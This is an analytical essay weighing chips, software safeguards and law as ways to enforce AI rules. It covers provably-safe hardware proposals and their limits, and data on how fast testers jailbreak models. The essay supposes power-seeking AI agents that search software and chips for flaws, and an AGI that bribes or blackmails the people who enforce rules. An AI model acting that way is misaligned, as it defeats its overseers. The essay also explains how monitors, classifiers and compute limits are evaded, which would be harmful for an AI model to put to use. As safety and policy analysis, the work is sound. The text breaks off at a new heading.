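# Hardware, software and law as ways of constraining AI: which can hold against capable adversaries

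## What are the three layers, and what does it mean for one to hold?

Developers train large AI models in data centres, where thousands of specialised chips work on one computation for weeks or months. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed rules for what happens there and for what the finished models may do, but they disagree about where to enforce them. The rules can be enforced at three layers: hardware (by the chip), software (by the model and the programs around it) and law (by courts and regulators).

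The choice of layer matters most against a capable adversary, meaning one with the skill, money and motive to defeat the rule. This could be a firm, a criminal group, a state or an AI system. Some researchers think only immutable hardware, which neither an attacker nor its maker can alter after it leaves the factory, could withstand the strongest adversaries, but others dispute this.

### One rule, enforced three ways

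As an example, a rule might forbid any training run above a set size without approval. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives two examples of real thresholds of this kind. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large runs until a second order revoked it in January 2025. Both imposed duties on developers but didn't require them to get approval, so the example rule is stricter than either. Computation appeals to rule-makers because large training runs need buildings that draw a great deal of power, sellers can deny chips to a buyer, and operations can be counted.

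A chip would enforce the rule by metering its own work and slowing down or stopping once it reached the limit set by a signed licence from the authority. The software that assigns chips to jobs would enforce it by adding up the computation requested and declining to start a large job that lacked approval. A statute would make the unapproved run an offence, so that a regulator could investigate and a court could fine the company or order it to stop.

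Each layer works from different information. A chip can count its own operations, but a training run spreads over thousands of chips, so the authority would have to add up the licences it issues to get the total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a server's processor can detect its own connections but may have no information about the cluster's overall layout, which operators' existing management software does have. Regulators rely mostly on what companies tell them. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

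Hardware and software constraints are meant to make violations impossible, while law mostly punishes them afterwards. Some laws do act before the harm, such as export controls, which bar the sale of advanced chips to certain countries. And some hardware protections only leave a trace of a violation, which a person then has to punish. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using prevention for harms so great that no later penalty on the developer would suffice, and penalties for the rest.

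### The vocabulary of chip security

Most of the terms below depend on digital signatures, which use a pair of numbers called keys. The signer signs with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the signer and that nobody has changed it since.

Every check on a device needs a component to carry it out, and that component needs a check of its own. This chain ends at the root of trust, the component whose correctness all the other checks assume. The glossary entry *roots of trust* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". An inspector who tests grocers' scales with a brass weight relies on the weight in the same way, and if the weight is wrong, faulty scales will pass.

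On a phone, the boot ROM plays this role. It is read-only code that runs first and checks what loads after it. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, this code becomes part of the chip during manufacture and contains an Apple public key. When the phone turns on, the boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the next program, the bootloader, and runs it only if Apple signed it. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system, and so on.

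A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that is meant to keep code and data secret and unaltered, even from whoever operates the machine. A hospital that analyses patient records on a rented cloud server might use one because the cloud company's staff could otherwise read the server's memory. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI describes the process in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The processor fetches encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to that job. It then computes on the data, isolated from all other programs, and encrypts the result before sending it back to memory.

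The definition in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, requires some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot read or alter the data in use, or alter the code. Code integrity matters a great deal for the example rule, because a program that counts operations is of little use if the operator can edit it. The rule also means that designers must treat a chip's users as possible attackers. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the work on chip security has aimed to protect those users.

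Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is and what software it runs. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document of the internet's main standards body, compares one form of attestation to a passport. A citizen shows a birth certificate to the passport office, which checks it and issues a passport, and a border officer accepts the passport without seeing the birth certificate. Similarly, a chip sends evidence to a verifier, which checks it and issues a result that a regulator relies on. According to ANSSI, the evidence contains a digital fingerprint of the running code, the processor model, the version of its built-in software, an identifier unique to the chip, and a signature made with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Attestation cannot stop anything by itself, because it only informs someone at a distance,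 who then has to decide what to do.

The remaining terms concern physical attacks on the device. O'Gara and colleagues define protection as tamper-resistant if it puts tampering beyond the budget of some relevant attackers but not all. A good bicycle lock is tamper-resistant because it stops a thief with bolt cutters but not one with a power grinder. A device is tamper-evident if an inspector can tell quickly and cheaply that someone has opened it, as with the seal on a medicine bottle.

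The history of medicine packaging shows why "tamper-resistant" and "tamper-evident" need to be kept apart. *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-the-Counter Human Drug Products* (1998), a rule from the US drug regulator, the FDA, recounts that history. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died from Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide, and the agency ordered "tamper-resistant" packaging. In 1991 two more people died, from Sudafed capsules whose package met the standard and bore many conspicuous signs of tampering. The agency changed the required term to "tamper-evident" because all packaging can be penetrated and it wanted buyers to look for the signs, which protect people only if someone checks for them.

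A tamper-responding device goes further and destroys what the attacker came for. Some cash machines permanently stain their banknotes with ink when they detect an attack on the cash container, which removes the expected reward of the crime (National Bank of Belgium, *What is an anti-theft device, or intelligent banknote neutralisation system (IBNS)?*). A chip could erase the secret keys it needs to start, or blow tiny fuses inside itself. O’Gara and colleagues call a protection "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat it, so whether a device qualifies depends on who is attacking.

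### Who might attack

Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers by their means. Commercial actors, who want to save licence costs or avoid reporting, look mainly for gaps in logic: built-in software that the chip fails to check properly, a mistake in the code that validates licences, or a way to arrange a training job so that monitoring programs misclassify it.

Well-resourced non-state groups, working from countries that tolerate them, can also carry out selective physical attacks using openly sold equipment. They might measure a chip's power consumption while it uses a secret key and work out the key from the fluctuations. They might also disturb the supply voltage when the chip verifies a licence, so that the check goes wrong.

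States have access to laboratories that diagnose faulty semiconductors, where technicians can strip off a chip's packaging, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks this work is too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. Ansari considers it a more serious threat that a state could plant a backdoor at the design, packaging or foundry stage, because every chip in the production run would then carry it.

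Attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale, from earlier work by Aarne and others, that combines this with how much an attacker will spend. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly fear discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend a lot but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend a lot and do not care who knows. A state can move along this scale even if its means stay the same. While it wants to keep its treaty partners, it may call off an attack that would leave evidence, so tamper-evident seals can deter it. Once it has left the treaty, it no longer has that reason to hold back, and the seals no longer deter it.

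Access matters too, because a modestly skilled attacker with a lot of access may achieve more than a highly skilled one with little. ANSSI's list of attackers runs from another customer on the same machine, through a dishonest administrator and a person with physical access to the server, to the manufacturer and anyone powerful enough to coerce suppliers.

Two adversaries fall outside Ansari's tiers. One is the AI system itself. O'Gara and colleagues list, among the risks of AI development, that developers might accidentally build agents that seek power. Such a system would run inside the software layer and on the chips themselves, and it could search both for flaws if it were skilled enough at programming. It would have to find a person or a machine to cut open an enclosure. Fines and prison terms would affect it only indirectly, through the people responsible for it.

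The other is the authority that writes the rules. It holds the keys that sign the licences, so it could approve its friends' training runs and refuse its critics' without breaking anything. Ansari warns that established AI firms might capture such a body and that authoritarian governments might abuse it. O'Gara and colleagues add that even an honest authority would attract attackers who want its powers. They recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency designed with a built-in way for government agencies to access voice messages. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

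### Six tests

The Confidential Computing Consortium concedes that there is no absolute security. Its stated aim is to ensure that an attack is not "economically or logically viable", and it admits that states and some academic institutions may weigh those considerations differently from other attackers. Calling a layer secure therefore means little without naming the adversary. Ansari proposes a standard that varies with the adversary. For firms and non-state groups, breaking the protection should cost more than obeying the rule. For states, an attack should leave evidence that an inspector can find. Six tests help to apply this kind of standard to very different protections, such as fuses and fines.

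The first is reach, meaning whom the protection binds. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account, but the customer can still use any chips in its own building and may find another provider abroad. A rule built into a chip binds only the owners of chips with that rule.

A protection should be tested separately for how hard it is to breach the first time and how hard it is to breach each time after that, because the two can differ greatly. Someone who has learned to rewire one chip under an ion beam still needs the beam, and hours of skilled labour, to rewire the next. But once one person has found and published a mistake in licence-checking code, others can exploit it with almost no effort. Sometimes an attacker needs only a few breaches. O'Gara and colleagues consider a rule that limits how many chips may exchange data at high speed. An attacker could divide a training run among several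 clusters that each obey the limit, break the protection on a handful of devices, and use those to pass along the averaged updates that the clusters have to share.

The next question is whether anyone notices a breach, because detection can lead to a sanction or a repair. An undetected breach can continue for years while other people keep relying on the protection, which may leave them worse off than if they had never trusted it.

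The fifth test is whether a layer can be repaired. Cryptographic methods become less secure as mathematicians find weaknesses and computers improve. The Confidential Computing Consortium observes that engineers can often replace an outdated method in software, but that this is generally impractical in hardware. Recovery also requires a component that is still trustworthy to check and install the replacement, and an attacker who controls the root of trust leaves no such component. Legislatures can amend a statute, although according to Ansari, revisions to computing thresholds lag behind advances in algorithms.

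The sixth test is whether the rule's wording captures what its drafters meant. Suppose they wanted nobody to build a dangerously capable model without approval, but set a limit on the number of operations used in training because operations are easier to measure than danger. A developer could stay under the limit and still build a dangerous model without approval. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. A model can also become more capable by using more computation for each answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

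The wording must also define what counts as one run. The language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and Ansari cites an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which a developer could hide this by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²² each. A judge could ask whether the 58 runs were really one, but a chip can apply only its specification, the exact, machine-checkable statement of what a system may do. If the specification doesn't provide for adding runs together, each of the 58 runs complies with it.

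## Why have some researchers argued that only hardware can hold?

The best-known argument for enforcing AI rules in hardware comes from the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that people can reliably control a very capable AI only if dangerous machines will not act without a mathematical proof that the action is allowed. People would write the rule and an AI could write the proof, but secure hardware would check it. The scheme is meant to hold against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human expert, and against people who use AGI to do harm.

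### The argument

Tegmark and Omohundro expect every AGI to be as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers, and later systems to be better. A flaw that ordinary users would hit once in a million attempts rarely causes an accident, but an attacker can search for it and needs to find it only once.

Tegmark and Omohundro then argue that training a model to behave well leaves such flaws. AI companies collect human judgements of a model's answers and adjust the model towards the preferred ones. They cite a theoretical result by Wolf and others that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. People who have a copy of the model don't need the prompt, because they can alter the model. After Meta gave researchers access to a language model in 2023, someone leaked it within a week.

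Law fails against this adversary for a different reason. People mostly obey laws because they sympathise with others or fear punishment, and an AGI might do neither. It could also manipulate the people who enforce the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro think, for example, that an AGI could persuade, bribe or blackmail the soldiers who carry out the procedure for launching a nuclear weapon. This premise is narrower than the others, because it rules out law only as the last defence against a rogue AI or a group beyond the reach of courts. It doesn't rule out law as a constraint on the companies that run AI systems, which fines can still deter.

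The positive half of the argument starts from the premise that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or break a law of physics. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) distinguishes mathematical proof from the courtroom kind, which means persuading a judge. The aim is to make the harm physically impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any device capable of great harm should act only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification.

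They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA and spreads it with drones. Under their proposal, the design program would release only designs with a proof of safety, the chips would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require their own proofs. The group would have to defeat all of these checks.

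### How a device would check a proof

The basic component is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Necula's original uses were modest, such as proving that a program never confuses one type of data with another.

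The method works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku that took an expert an hour. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker for the mathematical language Metamath that is only about 300 lines of code, short enough for a person to read and check. They would therefore let an untrusted AI write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

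They call a device that works this way provably compliant hardware. The rule it enforces is a provable contract, a term modelled on the "smart contracts" that run automatically on blockchains. Suppose the contract for a DNA synthesiser requires that every order carry a licensed biologist's signature and match nothing on a list of dangerous sequences. An AI writes a control program and a proof that the program always makes both checks before it starts the pumps. The synthesiser's chip checks the proof and runs the program only if every line follows from the ones before, regardless of which AI wrote the program or what that AI's goals were. A meta-contract would govern changes to the rules, for instance by setting out a voting procedure.

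Tegmark and Omohundro compare these guarantees to immutable laws of physics. Compliant hardware, they write, can no more run forbidden code than the universe can contain a perpetual motion machine. They limit the comparison to software, where it is fair, because a program cannot choose to run on different circuits. It does not extend to a person holding the chip, because circuits, unlike laws of physics, can be altered. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the problems that researchers still have to solve, and they accept that an attacker with enough energy could probably destroy any device. Their fallback is a device that erases its keys in response to tampering, but an attacker who only wants to disable the device can trigger the erasure deliberately.

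The scheme would also change the kind of AI people use, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks, the basis of today's leading models, too messy to verify. They would let a network learn a task and then have another AI extract what it learned as ordinary code. In the 2023 talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which a network learned to add binary numbers and an automated tool turned it into a short Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including ones that never appeared in training. A language model has learned vastly more than addition. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that a system able to put all its own knowledge into code might have to be an AGI already, and some researchers think that would be too late.

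### Does a missing proof mean that there is a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough, citing Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 (not his more famous incompleteness theorem). Gödel proved that, in standard first-order logic, if a statement is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies a list of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states, and infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

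This inference does not follow, because the theorem guarantees a violation only in some structure that satisfies the axioms, and that structure may not be the real device. Suppose an engineer describes a laboratory freezer with the single axiom that its door opens only when the controller sends a signal. The engineer cannot prove from this that the door stays shut until someone enters the right code, because the axiom doesn't specify what makes the controller send the signal. The real controller may still work correctly, and the missing proof shows only that the description lacks an axiom.

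If the axioms describe one finite machine completely, a computer could in principle examine every state and either find a violation or prove that there is none. But Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that this can take hopelessly long in the worst case. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So the failure to find a proof is weak evidence that none exists.

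If the axioms describe finite machines in general, even the principle fails. Gumbau Mezquita relies here on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no proof system can capture everything that is true of all finite structures. For example, suppose all the guests in a full hotel change rooms and no two end up in the same one. If the hotel is finite, every room must be full again. In an infinite hotel, each guest could move up by one and leave the first room empty. First-order axioms cannot state that a hotel is finite without limiting its size, so a proof would have to cover the infinite hotel too. No such proof exists, even though the claim is true of every finite hotel.

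A device can fail even though somebody has proved it safe. "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on," Omohundro (2013) wrote in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, adding that a system motivated to escape its constraints would look for situations that the model describes wrongly. Omohundro also held that designers can constrain physical systems only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory.

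An attack called Rowhammer shows how this happens. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* (If Anyone Builds It), a page accompanying a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, describes a computer whose circuit diagram makes it provably impossible for a program to change a certain memory cell. The attacker rapidly rewrites the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance changes the protected cell. The proof is correct for the diagram but doesn't hold for the physical chip, because the diagram leaves out this disturbance. In the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's (2024) essay *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Omohundro proposes extending the model to the electromagnetic and material physics of the memory. That would deal with Rowhammer but leaves open what the larger model omits.

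The practical proposal doesn't depend on the step from Gödel. A device that refuses to act without a proof is being cautious, whether or not a missing proof reveals a flaw. It will also reject some harmless programs, and two papers from 2026 show that this can't be avoided entirely. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) finds that any sound verifier of a very broad class leaves some true safety facts uncertified, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states its result in its title. Omohundro replies to such theorems that engineers need to verify only the programs they have designed to be verifiable, not every possible program. This seems right for a synthesiser's control program, but it is less reassuring for a general-purpose AI, whose usefulness depends on doing things that nobody planned for.

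### Can anyone write the rule?

The most common objection to the scheme, and I think the most serious, is that no one has a formal definition of "harm" or of "helping a terrorist". Even a correct proof about an accurate model protects nobody if it establishes the wrong property.

Nobody can write down a formula even for recognising a dog from the colour values of a photograph. The best available substitute is a trained neural network, which is the kind of object the proof was supposed to replace.

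*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), a broader proposal co-written by Tegmark and Omohundro, ranks safety specifications on a scale. At level 0 there is no specification. At level 2 it is written in ordinary language and interpreted by an opaque AI system. At level 7 it completely encodes everything that people might want in every context. The objection is strongest against the top of this scale, which Omohundro doesn't aim for. He replies that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes if they cover the machines that could cause them: DNA synthesisers, weapons, and drones that can carry dangerous payloads. Biological laboratories already have detailed safety rules for people, and the first contracts could be machine-checkable versions of these. Tegmark and Omohundro add that some valuable properties are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to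 a computer without valid credentials.

How well this reply works depends on the rule. "Make nothing without two valid signatures" is coarse and exact, but in the virus example Tegmark and Omohundro ask for designs that are provably safe for humans, which is neither. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, a software-testing specialist, estimates that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson (2024) notes in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that in 2022 researchers simulated a single, deliberately minimal cell for 20 minutes of its life, which was close to the limit of the field. By contrast, a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus might take years to show its effects.

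A synthesiser could instead refuse to make any pathogen on a list of known ones. Engineers can specify that rule, and it would stop an attacker who orders smallpox, but not one whose AI has designed a new pathogen, which is the attacker Tegmark and Omohundro are worried about. The coarse rules therefore work better for controlling who may use a machine than for controlling what it makes.

Another objection is that software can be proven to meet a harmful specification. Someone could specify that a plane will fly into whichever building its owner names, and an AI could write software that provably does so. The scheme addresses this by building the specification into the device, so the user supplies only the program and the proof. This stops a malicious owner of a compliant plane, but it lets whoever controls the standard choose the specification. The scheme also doesn't cover planes built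 without the checker, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global industry standard.

Training is a further difficulty because a chip has to run a new network to train it, before anyone has proved anything about the network. If advanced chips ran only proven code, they apparently couldn't train the networks that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on to discover new algorithms. One could instead try to prove that nothing can leave the training run except through the proof checker. But that is a claim about a physical building full of chips, cables and staff, so proving it requires the kind of model that Rowhammer defeats.

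### "Should" and "can't"

A later argument also favors hardware, based on the limits of specification. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, proposes that software continue to define what an AI *should* do while hardware limits what it *can* do.

In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025), Young first considers an AI that checks whether it has understood its instructions. In a simplified version of the problem, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints determine which meanings fit together. Young proves that deciding whether any consistent reading exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. With 100 ambiguous terms, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of meanings. Young concludes that a system that responds quickly to complex rules cannot be checking them completely.

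The result applies to the hardest cases, and Tegmark and Omohundro note that existing solvers do well on many practical problems of this kind. The result also has little effect on their own approach, because a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check even when it is hard to find. An AI could search for the solution, and a simple device could check it.

Young's other argument is that the specification must be incomplete. Let O stand for whether something is truly harmful and I for the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young claims that for any external concept with some ambiguity,

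I(O; I) < H(O).

For example, if a medical decision is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, H(O) is one bit, and the claim is that no specification contains the full bit needed to tell whether the decision is harmful.

The standard theory establishes only "less than or equal to". The two sides are equal whenever the specification settles every case correctly, so the strict inequality means that it never does. Young bases this on the premise that harm is ambiguous and lies outside the system. The premise is plausible, but the formula restates it more than it supports it. The formula also doesn't show whether the gap matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an incomplete specification isn't necessarily unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A stronger result would show that the gap is large. *Consequentialist Objectives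 and Catastrophe* (2026) attempts this by proving that, under certain conditions, a safe objective for an AI would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want.

Young proposes using physical components to limit a machine's speed, force and reach. A circuit breaker, for example, trips when the current is too high, regardless of the software's instructions or anyone's attempts at persuasion. But if no specification can fully capture harm, a limit on speed cannot either, since a slow robot can still hand a patient the wrong drug. Hardware can completely specify a speed limit, but so can software. The advantage of hardware is that a fault or an intruder in the software cannot switch the limit off.

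The robot is also the easier case, because force and speed are fairly directly related to injury. An AI in a data centre can do harm by writing text or code, and a chip has no comparable quantity to measure. It can count operations, but a dangerous model may need few of them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the problem to specifications that are closed and fixed, and a rule built into unchangeable circuitry would be the most closed kind.

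Young presents the hardware bounds as a complement to software, and leaves open whether they could also make the specification problem smaller. They might, since a robot bolted to the floor, for example, needs no rule about stairs. More generally, physical limits reduce how reliably an agent could bring about each outcome, and the bound in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* depends partly on that reliability.

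### What AI-written proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 argument depended partly on a forecast about AI's ability to verify software. They conceded that no AI could yet do this well enough for their purposes, and that people had verified a small operating-system core only with enormous effort. They expected AI to change this soon, and it did in 2026.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof includes 29,500 intermediate theorems and has 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It is based on a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's work, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a human effort to do the same. In November, the mathematician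 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. This proof has 17 million lines of Lean.

No person could check either proof by reading it, but nobody needed to. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof a day after its release. This strongly supports the idea that people can rely on an untrusted AI's reasoning if a simple enough program checks it.

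The certification also shows what people still had to check. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes four tests that Buzzard had set out eight days before the release. The first three were that the theorem was stated correctly, that the code compiled, and that nobody had slipped in an altered definition or an extra axiom. The fourth guarded against errors in Lean's own checker, which had once contained a flaw that its developers fixed within four hours of its discovery. Several independently written checkers therefore also went through the proof, one of them in just over three minutes. Developers could not fix a flaw in four hours if the checker were built permanently into a chip.

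The check on the statement is the one that bears on specifications. Lean verifies that the proof establishes the theorem as written, but a person has to judge whether that theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library, and specialists had examined it. The release also covers a generalised version with its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the results and finds places where a "less than" sign excludes real exceptions. Changing it to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false.

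Mathematicians had agreed for well over a century on what the hypothesis meant, and it still took experts to confirm that a few lines expressed it. There is no such agreement about harm, and a proof can succeed even when the specification is harmful. An AI can translate a rule from ordinary language into logic, but somebody has to check that the translation means what people intended, and the proof checker cannot do that. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves want humans to stay in charge of this step, with AI assistance.

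Proofs about physical devices face an additional problem. The equations for a chip only approximate it, which leaves room for attacks such as Rowhammer, and engineers have to take measurements to find out how close the approximation is. Number theory doesn't have this problem because its axioms define its subject. Dickson uses the 2021 landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars to show how much a proof about a physical system can leave out. Engineers verified that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the descent itself or about a transistor failing on the way down. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden additions.

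The gain is real and immediate for ordinary software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that AI coding agents will make formal verification practical for much of the infrastructure that AI runs on, such as the programs that determine which files a process may read. Even there, engineers often verify a model of the program rather than the program itself. Amazon's cloud division, for example, proves security properties of a Lean model of its access-control language and then tests the working code against that model, according to Lean's website. Formal verification strengthens software at least as much as hardware, which weakens the case that only hardware can hold, although verified software still depends on the chip it runs on.

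A small bet tests the physical half of the programme. Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. In the discussion below their essay, Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that no such design, with at least three working copies, would exist by the end of 2026. If one does, expert lock-pickers will have until the end of 2027 to open it. The supporter later put the chance of meeting the first deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started. Another participant thought that much of the difficulty would be in defining "pick", since an attacker might use a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and adjustable teeth.

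## How well do software safeguards hold?

The companies that run today's leading AI models enforce their rules mainly in software, without formal proofs or special chips. Most of these rules concern misuse, such as using a model to make a chemical weapon or break into a bank. Governments and independent groups regularly try to defeat the safeguards, and their tests provide a fairly good record of how long it takes.

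### Where the safeguards sit

Some safeguards are trained into the model. The developer rewards it for refusing dangerous requests, and the tendency to refuse becomes part of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Testers call a way around safeguards a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new method for each request.

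Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers on the provider's servers. OpenAI's safety report on one of its models, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower model that then decides whether the answer is too dangerous to show. For riskier uses, other classifiers monitor the answering model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer.

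A classifier can also redirect a request to another model instead of blocking it. When someone uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for hacking, the classifiers pass the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5, Fable 5's less restricted counterpart, did far better.

Providers also watch what each customer does over time, because a long series of requests to find software flaws may be malicious even if each request looks innocent on its own. OpenAI can restrict or ban an account that looks suspicious, and it gives vetted security researchers a more permissive service. In OpenAI's tests, Astra built a working demonstration of an attack in 2.4% of cases under the ordinary safeguards and in 92% under those for vetted users.

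Agents, which are models that can run programs, open files and use the internet, need a further kind of limit because they can do damage without giving anyone forbidden information. An operator can confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, and restrict which files, passwords and network connections it can reach. A second AI system may also monitor the agent's actions. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so the company warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

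Only the trained refusals are part of the model. The classifiers, account checks and monitors run on computers the provider controls, so they constrain only people who use the model through the provider.

### How long skilled testers need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has attacked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two systems that came out six months apart. An expert used a weakness that was already public to get the earlier one to help with biological misuse in ten minutes. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. AISI thinks a novice would need far longer.

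Safeguards improved more slowly outside biology, which is one of the most heavily defended areas. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours to break, while those against other harmful content took ten minutes. Smarter models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them.

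By 2026 hacking had become the main concern. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time. According to the security company Penligent, AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests on the next model, GPT-5.6, up to its launch in July. Some took only hours to find, although the testers had much more access than an ordinary user.

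For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the dollar cost of jailbreaking four models by running several hundred thousand automated prompts against them. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field cost $58, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

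A criminal group could easily afford $14,000. The estimate assumes a low-effort attacker who combines known techniques, which helps explain why AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6 repeatedly while FAR.AI's tools did not. OpenAI had also been fixing the flaws that earlier testers reported. But for many purposes, an attacker doesn't have to break the strongest model. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so FAR.AI argues that safety across the industry depends heavily on the weakest of the leading models.

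The results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, were better. Four private companies attacked its safeguards, with feedback on which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which exclude jailbreaks that leave the model too impaired to be of much use. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had the advantage of access to the model's reasoning and the company's internal policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" in Claude Fable 5.1.

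Trained refusals have improved too, but the percentages can mislead. On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Even so, the calculation shows why a refusal rate that sounds high may not stop a persistent attacker.

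OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that a serious cyberattack requires dozens to hundreds of successful requests, and that the attacker's effort would grow exponentially if each one needed its own jailbreak, which is why the company concentrates on universal jailbreaks. But the effort grows exponentially only if a refusal sends the attacker back to the start. If the attacker can retry the failed step, an attack with *k* steps needs about *k*/*p* attempts on average, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With 50 steps and *p* = 0.085, that is about 590 attempts, which would be tedious by hand but easy to automate. The argument therefore depends on account checks, because a provider that notices the first few dozen attempts can ban the attacker before the rest.

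### When anyone can download the model

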